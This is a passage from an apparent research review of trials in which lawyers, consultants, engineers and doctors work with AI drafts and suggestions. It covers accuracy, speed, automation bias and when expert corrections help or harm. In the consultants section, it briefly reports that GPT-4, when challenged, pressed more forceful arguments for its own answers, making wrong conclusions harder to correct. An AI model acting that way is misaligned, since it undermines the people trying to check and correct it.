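Legal researchers have run randomised trials, which avoid the climate study's main weakness. In the first, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave some law students GPT-4 for realistic legal tasks and graded the results without knowing who had used it. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

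In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues tested two tools from late 2024. One was o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering. The other was Vincent AI, a legal product that bases its answers on legal sources it looks up. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), a University of Michigan magazine, 127 students each completed two tasks with each tool and two without AI. The tasks included a client email, a contract and an analysis of a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) gives the results by tool.

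| | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, on four of six tasks | 10% to 28% | 8% to 15% |
| Time saved, on five of six tasks | 12% to 28% | 14% to 37% |
| Invented facts or sources, in total | 11 | 3 |

The students used each tool for about 254 assignments, so at most about 4% of the assignments done with o1-preview and about 1% of those done with Vincent contained an invention. According to the 2025 abstract of *AI-Powered Lawyering*, students using Vincent produced about as many inventions as students working without AI. Even a small difference between the tools matters, because a court can sanction a lawyer who cites a case that doesn't exist.

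Most of the gain in quality came from clearer, better organised and more professional writing. LawNext reports only mixed evidence that the tools made the work more accurate, though o1-preview deepened the analysis in three tasks. A lawyer who already writes well might therefore gain less than these students did.

Schwarcz and colleagues also report productivity gains of 50% to 130%. If productivity means quality per minute, combining o1-preview's largest quality gain with its largest time saving would raise it by only 78%. An average of each student's own ratio can be higher, because a few students who finish very quickly pull it up. The separate figures for time and quality are a better basis for deciding whether to use a tool.

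### When AI revises a good memo

Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes a later trial at the University of Minnesota, in which about 100 law students used AI at different stages of the same piece of work. Students had up to 75 minutes to combine five sources into a statement of a legal rule, and half of them used Gemini 2.5 Pro for this. Everyone then wrote a second memo without AI, applying the rule to a client's case, and finally had 20 minutes to revise that memo with Gemini.

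Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that AI improved the statement of the rule by 50% to 70%, and that students who had used it later did better on the client's case. Minnesota Law presents the later improvement as a sign that early use of AI strengthened their reasoning. A simpler explanation is that students could consult their first memo while writing the second, and those who had used AI had a better first memo. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* describes the researchers' conclusion more cautiously, saying that AI neither harmed nor promoted independent reasoning.

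In the last stage, the model revised the person's draft, reversing the usual arrangement. Weak memos tended to improve, while strong ones sometimes got worse. Law360 quotes Schwarcz's suggestion that tiredness and time pressure may have contributed. Chance probably did too, because a memo that scores very highly has usually had some luck with its grader, so its next version will tend to score lower even if it is just as good. Nobody revised a memo without AI, so the trial can't separate these causes from harm done by the model. Still, a lawyer with a strong memo has reason to check the model's changes one by one instead of accepting them all at once.

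### Debt cases, one requirement at a time

The most useful legal trial for this report gave reviewers a set of separate findings to check. When someone who is sued over a debt doesn't respond, a court can decide the case for the company that sued. Before it does, court staff should check that the company has met a list of legal requirements. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles have about four minutes per case. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, examined 188 cases the court had decided this way and found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused to rule for the company.

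They built an assistant that recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each requirement and highlights the quotations or tables it relied on in the original document. In a randomised trial, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without it. On average, the assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on each requirement and spent 12.8 seconds (26%) less time on it. Over the seven requirements, this shortens the review of a case by about a minute and a half.

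Worledge and colleagues also report how the assistant did alone, so all three comparisons from the start of this reference are possible.

| Share of decisions that were right | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
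| Average of all seven requirements | 88% | 93% | 94% |

The students did better with the assistant than without it. On average, their corrections improved its recommendations slightly, but that gain is small enough to be due to chance. Their changes made the recommendations slightly worse on one measure, whether the amounts matched.

Students saved the most time when they would otherwise have had to search about 55 pages for one fact. They saved less time when tracing who had owned the debt, which takes more reasoning, and that saving could have been due to chance. Worledge and colleagues suggest looking for tasks where people can verify an answer faster than they can produce one.

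Court staff might benefit less than these students because they know the cases better. But they might benefit more because the students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, which made the unaided group stronger than a busy court. The court had rejected none of the requests in a sample of 92, although six had serious defects.

### What practising lawyers report

The evidence from practising lawyers is weaker, and much of it concerns older tools. Legal Futures' *GenAI helps lawyers overcome 'blank page syndrome'* reports that 77% of lawyers surveyed after trials at the firm Ashurst agreed that AI got them to a first draft faster, but this doesn't account for the time they then spent checking the draft. Oregon State Bar's *Beyond the Hype* describes a test in which one legal tool matched or beat a group of lawyers on five of six tasks, but the lawyers worked without the tool.

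In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced public defenders asked 100 questions of Google's NotebookLM, which could draw on a small set of relevant legal briefs, and 66% of the answers had problems. These ranged from invented citations to excessive length, so the figure doesn't show how many of the answers the defenders could have fixed quickly.

Some problems take much longer to find than others. A lawyer can look up whether a case exists in seconds. But one defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) complained that legal research tools often cite real cases for principles those cases don't support. A lawyer can discover this only by reading the case, which is the work the tool was meant to save. Lawyers don't always do even the quick check. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), invented material was still appearing in prominent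 firms' court filings in April 2026.

Schwarcz, Das and colleagues (2026) argue that lawyers often struggle to understand an AI answer about a complex or unfamiliar issue well enough to evaluate it, and that junior lawyers struggle most. If they are right, a senior lawyer might benefit from an AI draft that a junior colleague should not be given. Better models alone might not remove this difficulty.

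### Consultants on both sides of the frontier

The experiment that Lijo cites, in which consultants worked faster but were less often right, is from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly gave some of 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants access to GPT-4. The title refers to the uneven boundary between what a model can and can't do. Two tasks that look equally hard to a person may fall on opposite sides of it.

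One group of 18 tasks lay inside the boundary. For example, consultants had to come up with ideas for a new shoe and then plan how to develop and market it. Those with GPT-4 completed 12% more of the tasks, worked 25% faster, and produced work that graders scored over 40% higher.

The researchers designed another task to be just beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the notes changed how they should read it. About 84% of the consultants without AI chose the right brand, compared with 70% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who used GPT-4 after a short training session on it.

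GPT-4 is now very old, and a current model may well pick the right brand. The tasks also differed in form as well as in difficulty for the model, so either difference could have contributed to the contrast. A consultant with ten ideas for a shoe can ignore the three bad ones, but one recommending a brand has a single answer, and good writing can't correct an answer based on a misread spreadsheet.

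Later studies support both halves of the result but have not repeated the contrast on current models. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked 776 Procter & Gamble employees to develop product ideas. Individuals with AI did about as well as pairs without it. This task, too, had no single right answer. Some of the same researchers also studied consultants who challenged GPT-4's analysis of a business problem. GPT-4 often responded with more forceful arguments for its answer, which makes a wrong conclusion harder to correct.

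### Hazards for an engineer to accept or reject

Safety engineers already do part of their work as lists. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for finding accidents that can happen even when no part is broken. Engineers first write down the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as an aircraft leaving the runway. They then draw a diagram of what controls what. For each command in the diagram, they ask what would happen if it were missing, came when it shouldn't, came at the wrong time, lasted too long or stopped too soon. One result, called an unsafe control action, might be "the automatic brake controller brakes during take-off". Finally, they work out scenarios that could cause the loss, such as a faulty sensor that makes the controller behave as if the aircraft had landed.

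System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for identifying hazards in a system. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate that a small system with 20 commands can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. They gave GPT-4o the diagram of an aircraft's braking system, with lists of losses and hazards, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 scenarios. People familiar with STPA then sorted GPT-4o's answers.

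| | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| Scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

Earlier studies that Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite had found only about half of such output correct, or less.

The figure for the scenarios is misleadingly high. The prompt included hazards from other systems, such as a satellite failing to collect scientific data, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were linked to these. The sorters marked all 22 as correct and useful, although a satellite has nothing to do with an aircraft's brakes. Without them, 27 of the 50 scenarios (54%) count as correct and useful, and some of those concern other parts of the aircraft, such as a broken wing. An engineer responsible for the brakes would probably keep fewer.

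The result for unsafe control actions is more convincing, because each action had to refer to a command in the diagram. But the example comes from a public handbook, so GPT-4o may have seen it in training. The sorters also weren't working on a real aircraft, so they didn't have to act on what they kept.

### Why a list tolerates errors better

Suppose an engineer needs one minute to judge each of those 50 unsafe control actions. After 50 minutes she has 39 she can use, and she has spent 11 minutes on the ones she rejected. She doesn't have to repair the rejected ones, and they don't affect the other 39. If she stops halfway, she still has about 20 she can use.

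Now suppose a model gives her a single conclusion that rests on ten steps, each with the same 78% chance of being right. If the errors are independent and every step matters, the whole argument is sound only 8% of the time. She also has to redo whatever follows from a faulty step. If she stops after checking five steps, she can't yet rely on the conclusion.

Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints with AI help. Highlighting relevant passages cut their time by 30% without a measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither time nor quality. Readers can skip a badly chosen highlight, but they can't easily tell what a summary has left out or distorted.

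Lists lose some of this advantage when all their items depend on the same input. If the diagram of a braking system leaves out the pilot's manual override, checking individual items won't reveal how the override could fail. In Raeisdanaei and colleagues' method, engineers draw the diagram themselves. In the tool from Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, a model draws it. The tool then creates a slot for each way each command could be unsafe, and the model must fill the slot or explain why it doesn't apply. This exposes gaps in the list but not in the diagram. A wrong diagram is therefore a fundamental error, even though everything built on it is a list.

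A list can also look more complete than it is. Raeisdanaei and colleagues counted how many of the 50 suggestions were good, but not how many dangers the list left out. An engineer who would have found 45 unsafe control actions alone could do worse with the list if she kept its 39 good suggestions and looked no further.

Sometimes a decision depends on several items together. In the debt cases, one unmet requirement can be enough to stop or reduce a judgment. If errors on the seven requirements were independent, the students would have got all seven right in about 42% of cases working alone and 63% with the assistant. That is a large improvement, but even with the assistant they would have made at least one mistake in more than a third of cases.

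## Errors experts miss and right answers they change

In the debt cases, the student could decide wrongly by accepting a wrong recommendation or by overruling a right one. Anyone who corrects drafts can make the same two errors, so every finished report falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the draft was right and whether the finished report is right. In this invented example, three engineers each corrected the same hundred culvert drafts, 94 of which were right.

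| Draft | Final report | Outcome | Engineer A | Engineer B | Engineer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Kept | 89 | 91 | 85 |
| Right | Wrong | Spoiled | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Wrong | Right | Repaired | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Missed | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| | | Total right | 91 | 91 | 91 |

All three engineers end up with 91 right reports, but they don't have the same problem. B let every wrong draft through. C repaired every wrong draft but also "corrected" nine reports that had nothing wrong with them. A manager who knew only the 91% might tell all three to be more suspicious, which could make C worse. The overall figure also treats all wrong reports alike, although C's nine might mean slightly oversized pipes and B's six might mean flooded roads. (The "missed" row also includes drafts in which an expert noticed a fault and then put in another wrong answer.)

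Whether corrections improve a set of drafts depends on how selective they are. If p is the share of drafts that are right, the expert improves on the model only when

share of wrong drafts repaired / share of right drafts spoiled > p / (1 − p)

When drafts are right 94% of the time, an expert's corrections improve accuracy overall only if the share of wrong drafts she repairs is more than about 16 times the share of right drafts she spoils. C repaired 100% of the wrong drafts and spoiled 9.6% of the right ones, a ratio of about 10, so even an engineer who catches every error can make the reports less accurate overall. When drafts are right 70% of the time, a ratio of 2.4 is enough. An expert who keeps repairing and spoiling drafts at the same rates can therefore go from improving them to making them worse as the model gets better.

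### Errors planted in messages to patients

Researchers can count missed errors most easily when they plant the errors themselves. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports a simulation in which 20 practising primary care physicians reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained a significant error. One misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

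At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only one physician corrected all four. Five noticed the problem with the sick child. Seven to nine physicians sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four must have edited each draft and still left the error in.

These errors need different kinds of checking. A careful reader can spot a misspelled drug in the draft itself, but the two emergencies were in the patients' messages. A reply about stomach bugs can make sense on its own, so the physician could see what was wrong only by reading the parent's message as if no answer existed yet.

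Afterwards, 19 of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 18 trusted the AI's performance and 15 thought the drafts were safe to use. Usefulness ratings can't reveal missed errors, because the raters don't know they missed them.

The simulation is good evidence that doctors miss serious errors in drafts, although these physicians answered fictitious patients and may be more careful with their own. Medical Economics mentions no group that answered the same messages without drafts, so we can't tell how many of the overlooked emergencies the physicians would have caught without them. It also gives no figures on what the physicians did to the 14 sound drafts.

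### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

A randomised trial comes closer to testing the cause. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. A random half received the model's ordinary suggestions, and the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

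The group given sound suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with an interval from 8.3 to 19.7. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where the suggestions had no errors, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

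The trial's conclusion is that wrong advice lowered performance by inducing automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine against one's own judgement. That is plausible, but the design can't fully support it because neither group worked without a model. A doctor who recognises a wrong suggestion, ignores it and does the case alone will still tend to score lower than a colleague who was given the right answer. The 14-point difference therefore includes both the harm from wrong advice and the lost benefit of correct advice.

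Two other experiments did include an unaided comparison. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, in which correct advice made a correct decision ten times as likely (presumably meaning the odds) and wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below the unaided level. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. Each read 60 examinations with and without an AI that marked suspicious areas. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and its organisers deliberately included many AI errors in the test set, but the readers clearly did worse on those cases with the AI than without it.

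This harm also occurs outside experiments. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of cases in which a computer reading of a heart tracing wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of the cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm and blood clotting.

### Telling automation bias from anchoring

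*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the errors that automation bias causes into errors of commission, where a clinician follows wrong advice despite having contrary information, and errors of omission, where a clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. The unmarked cancers led to errors of omission. An engineer makes an error of commission when she approves a farmland runoff value that the aerial photograph in front of her contradicts.

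*Anchoring* happens when seeing an answer first pulls a person's own answer towards it, even if they don't trust the machine that produced it. The engineer might doubt the draft's value of 0.3 and raise it to 0.45, when she would have chosen 0.6 without a draft. This would appear as a correction in a record of her edits.

The two biases would look different in the road authority's data. It could detect automation bias by comparing engineers who got a wrong draft with engineers who got none, and counting how often each group made the draft's mistake. If 10% of unaided engineers use the farmland value for a retail park and 50% of those with the faulty draft do, the draft accounts for most of the second group's errors. It could detect anchoring by giving half the engineers a draft with a value of 0.3 and the other half one with 0.8. If both groups change the number, but the first ends up below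 0.6 and the second above it, the engineers were anchored.

The order of work also helps to separate anchoring from trust in the machine. An engineer who writes down her own value before opening the draft can't be anchored by it, but she may still give up her answer because she trusts the machine more. Many studies lack these comparisons and call any acceptance of wrong advice automation bias. Some of that acceptance may have little to do with machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert.

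### Doctors who scored below their model

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that experts fail to benefit from good advice. In late 2023, the researchers gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference works, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which physicians had used GPT-4 scored each answer on its possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

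The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Many people took this to mean that the doctors had overruled better diagnoses from GPT-4.

But nobody gave the doctors the answers that scored 92%. Goh and colleagues obtained those with a carefully developed prompt that included the case and the questions, while the doctors wrote their own prompts for a chatbot. More than a quarter of the doctors had used such a model at most once. Some may never have received the right answer, so this trial can't show how often doctors changed a right answer to a wrong one. The grading may also have favoured a model that fills in every box over a doctor with ten minutes per case.

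GPT-4 is now long out of date, and doctors have benefited more from AI in several later trials. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided how to treat patients rather than diagnosing them, and those with GPT-4 scored more than 6 points higher. *From Tool to Teammate* tested a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on a diagnosis. Some physicians saw the model's analysis first, and others gave their own assessment first. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, worked on hard kidney cases with or without suggestions from GPT-5.

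| Trial | Model | Doctors alone | Doctors with model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 85% (model first), 82% (model second) | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The rows use different cases and scoring, so only the differences within a row are very informative. In both later trials, the doctors scored higher with the model than without it, but still lower than the model alone.

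In the kidney trial, doctors in the AI group first listed up to three diagnoses, then saw GPT-5's fixed suggestions and could revise their list. In 178 answers, the doctor's first list was wrong and the suggestion was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. Only one of 69 right answers became wrong after the doctor saw a wrong suggestion.

That one in 69 probably understates how often the doctors gave in to wrong advice, because the 69 seem to be all the answers that were right at first, including those where GPT-5 agreed with the doctor. If GPT-5 was wrong for only ten of them, for example, the doctors gave in one time in ten.

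Oddly, the AI group got only 25.4% of its answers right before seeing any suggestion, against 37.2% for the doctors working without AI. This might be due to chance, or the AI group may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming. Either way, the fair measure of the gain is the 20-point difference between the groups' final scores, not the AI group's 32-point improvement on its own first attempt. A doctor who can look things up would probably gain less than 20 points, since the doctors without AI apparently had no other resources to consult either.

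Doctors accepted drafts too readily in the message simulation but rejected suggestions too readily in the kidney trial. The tasks differed in many ways, but one likely reason is whether the AI or the doctor went first. With a message, the doctor started from a draft that looked finished. With a kidney case, the doctor had already committed to a diagnosis, which can also act as an anchor. That commitment may have led doctors to keep both the 68 right answers and the 93 wrong ones. In *From Tool to Teammate*, the order changed the average score by only three points. This doesn't rule out anchoring, because anchoring on a model that scores 90% generally improves a doctor's score.

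### Fewer errors on real heart patients

Results were better in a trial that used real patients' records. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) had nine general cardiologists assess 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. For each patient, one cardiologist worked alone and another used AMIE, a medical AI system from Google. Specialists in these diseases, who didn't know which assessments were assisted, found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unaided ones. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assisted assessments and 37.4% of the unaided ones.

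The cardiologists also caught some of AMIE's mistakes. The system once reported an abnormality of the heart muscle that wasn't in the scan report, and withdrew it when the cardiologist asked. In another case, two measurements of a patient's heart function disagreed, and AMIE concluded that one must be wrong. Both were right, because the patient had been treated between the two tests. The cardiologist found this in the patient's chart, but AMIE didn't have that information.

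O'Sullivan and colleagues compare cardiologists with and without AMIE but don't report specialists' grades for AMIE alone, so we can't tell whether the cardiologists' changes improved its assessments overall. Some of the errors the cardiologists attributed to AMIE were diagnoses that contradicted their own opinion. The cardiologists were generalists working on rare diseases, so AMIE may have been right in some of those cases. An organisation that logs every expert disagreement as a model error would have the same difficulty, because it would record an expert's change from a right answer to a wrong one as a correction.

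### Deciding and creating

People outside medicine also do worse than the models they use. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The paper compared scores on different scales using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores.

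On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination falls at about the 41st percentile of the better performer's scores. This second comparison is strict, because an employer has to choose between the person and the AI before knowing which will do better.

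The average combines two situations with opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (+0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). One research team tested both situations with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. At identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. So per hundred hotel reviews, people introduced four more errors into the AI's answers than they corrected, and per hundred birds, they corrected 17 more than they introduced. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

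The result also depended on the kind of task. The combination fell short of the better performer by 0.27 when people chose between fixed options, but came out ahead by 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain for creating rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically clear. The likely reason is that creative work can be divided into parts, while in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then chose between them. Correcting a draft analysis involves both kinds of task, because the engineer creates a report but also has to decide, for example, whether the runoff value is 0.3 or 0.6.

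Most participants also had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined all 74 papers behind these results and found that most experiments lacked features that help people learn, such as feedback on whether they had been right. Where people did get feedback, people and AI together did somewhat better, though the evidence is tentative. A radiologist whose patients go on to have biopsies may learn which drafts to distrust, but the drainage engineer might wait twenty years for a storm that shows whether a draft was wrong.

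### Whether the older results still apply

Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis were not generative models, so its result might not hold for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis.

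| Combination compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The pattern is the same, although the second figure for 2026 comes from only the 171 results in experiments that also tested the AI alone. The agents may have misread some studies, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results vary so much between experiments that neither average is a good forecast for any particular office.

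Reviews limited to health care suggest the same, with less certainty. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which AI generally helped clinicians, but clinicians with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies. Two of these could be combined on accuracy, and their estimate is compatible with anything from a twelfth of the unaided accuracy to 33 times as much, a range too wide to show whether collaboration raised or lowered accuracy.

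So the shortfall has persisted through one change of technology. The published experiments lag behind the newest models, but better models alone probably won't remove the shortfall. A more accurate model leaves fewer errors to fix and more right answers that the expert could wrongly change, so the expert has to be more selective to avoid lowering overall accuracy.

In August 2026, Emanuel and three colleagues took this argument to its conclusion in the medical journal JAMA. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), they think AI alone will probably soon provide better care than physicians, or physicians supervising AI, at five mental tasks such as diagnosis and choosing tests. Two of the four hold commercial positions in autonomous care.

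The main weakness of their argument is that nearly all the evidence comes from written cases and simulations, where someone has already gathered the relevant facts and the doctor and the model have the same information. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 clinical studies in which models did better than people in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. An expert who knows something that the model wasn't given, like the cardiologist with the patient's chart or the engineer who once sat in traffic outside the retail park, can correct errors that reasoning from the model's information alone would not reveal. Where experts have no such knowledge and the model is clearly better, the case for letting them change its answers is weak.

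### How far expertise protects

Experts resist wrong advice better than novices do, but not very well. The clearest figures come from an experiment that Sánchez describes, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and made the first ten correct to earn the radiologists' trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

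| Radiologists' experience | Right ratings when the suggestion was right | Right ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms right. As in the Pakistani trial, part of each drop in accuracy may have occurred because readers lacked correct advice, not because wrong advice misled them. The product was also wrong in 30% of the test cases, far more often than systems in clinical use.

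Results from real screening look very different. Sánchez also reports a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, in which AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI. AI can help radiologists even if its errors easily mislead them, as long as it seldom makes such errors.

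Expertise may also make people more likely to change right answers to wrong ones. epocrates, citing the JAMA article, reports that 75% of studies of algorithmic advice find reluctance to follow algorithms, and that this reluctance is strongest among people with high expertise. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's list of possible diagnoses improved the work of less experienced physicians, though biased suggestions removed much of that gain. The list did not improve the work of specialists, who may have had little room to improve or may have dismissed suggestions that would have helped.

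Two trials found no clear effect of experience, though both were too small to rule one out. Goh and colleagues saw similar results for senior and junior doctors, and Bentegeac and colleagues found no significant difference by specialty or years of practice. Seniority alone is therefore a poor reason to assume that someone will catch a model's errors. How well they do the particular task without help is probably a better guide.

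### Skill after months of help

Experts' unaided ability may decline if they use AI every day. The direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI systems highlight possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. Sánchez describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. The study covered only examinations done without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the system was introduced.

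Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations. The drop was 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the analysis adjusted for other recorded differences.

The examinations weren't randomized, so something else may have changed over those six months, such as the mix of patients or the season. The study can't show whether the drop lasted, or whether the doctors had lost skill or were just paying less attention without the system. It also concerns spotting things on a screen, and the skills used to correct a written analysis may fade faster or more slowly. Sánchez searched the literature in July and August 2026 and found no other study with direct evidence of such a loss.

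If checking skill does fade, a manager who tracks only speed won't notice, because a checker who misses more errors finishes sooner. Suppose the share of faulty drafts that the drainage engineer catches falls from 90% to 71%, a drop of about a fifth, like the drop in the Polish detection rate. With the model that is right 70% of the time, her share of correct reports falls from 95.7% to about 90%, while her average time per report falls from 31 minutes to 28.

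## Arranging the work between expert and model

All the physicians in the Pakistani trial had learned to evaluate AI output critically, and wrong suggestions still lowered their scores. An organisation may improve results more by changing the task than by asking experts to be more careful. It can decide which reports get a draft, what form the draft takes, when the expert sees it and when she should abandon it. Researchers have tested some of these choices, but mostly on short tasks with one right answer, so their results are only a rough guide for long reports.

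### Which tasks get a draft

The simplest measure is to withhold the model's drafts from the expert on tasks where fundamental errors are common. Take the engineer's one-hour culvert reports again, with the model that gets 70% of them right. Suppose four in five reports are about farmland, where the drafts are right 85% of the time, and the rest are about recently developed land, where they are right only 10% of the time. As before, she checks each draft for fifteen minutes and notices nine out of ten faulty ones.

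| | Average time per report | Reports that are right |
|---|---|---|
| No drafts | 60 minutes | 95% |
| A draft for every report | 31.2 minutes | 95.7% |
| Drafts for farmland only | 30.5 minutes | 97.3% |

Withholding the bad drafts saves her less than a minute per report, but it cuts the number of faulty reports by more than a third. When she uses a draft for built-up land, the report takes her almost 64 minutes and is right only 87% of the time, which can't be seen from the 70% average.

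The rule has to use something the authority knows before anyone opens the draft. Here, a technician could compare an old map with a new one and send every site with new buildings to an engineer, with no draft attached.

Another approach is to divide cases by how confident the AI is. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested this in an online fact-checking experiment. The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the rest, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases. People made less effort when the AI looked confident. They also gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own judgement.

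The road authority can't copy this policy directly, because an engineer has to sign every report. The engineer may also know things the model doesn't. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, while background information about the patient did. So before buying a drafting tool, the authority could check whether its engineers have recent photographs and flood records for every site.

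Deciding separately for each case whether to use the expert, the model or both may not be worth the effort. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) describes a method that does this for X-rays, choosing between an AI's reading, a radiologist's reading, and a radiologist's reading with AI help. When the analysis ignored the radiologists' time, the method scored 0.025 higher, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, than its benchmark, which was apparently the best single arrangement for all cases. When the analysis gave their time enough weight, the method used the AI for every case.

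### Full draft, list or critic

A full draft from the model saves the expert the most writing, but it also sets the method and framing before she has thought about them. A list of candidates leaves those choices to her. Such lists worked well in hazard analysis because one bad item doesn't affect the others.

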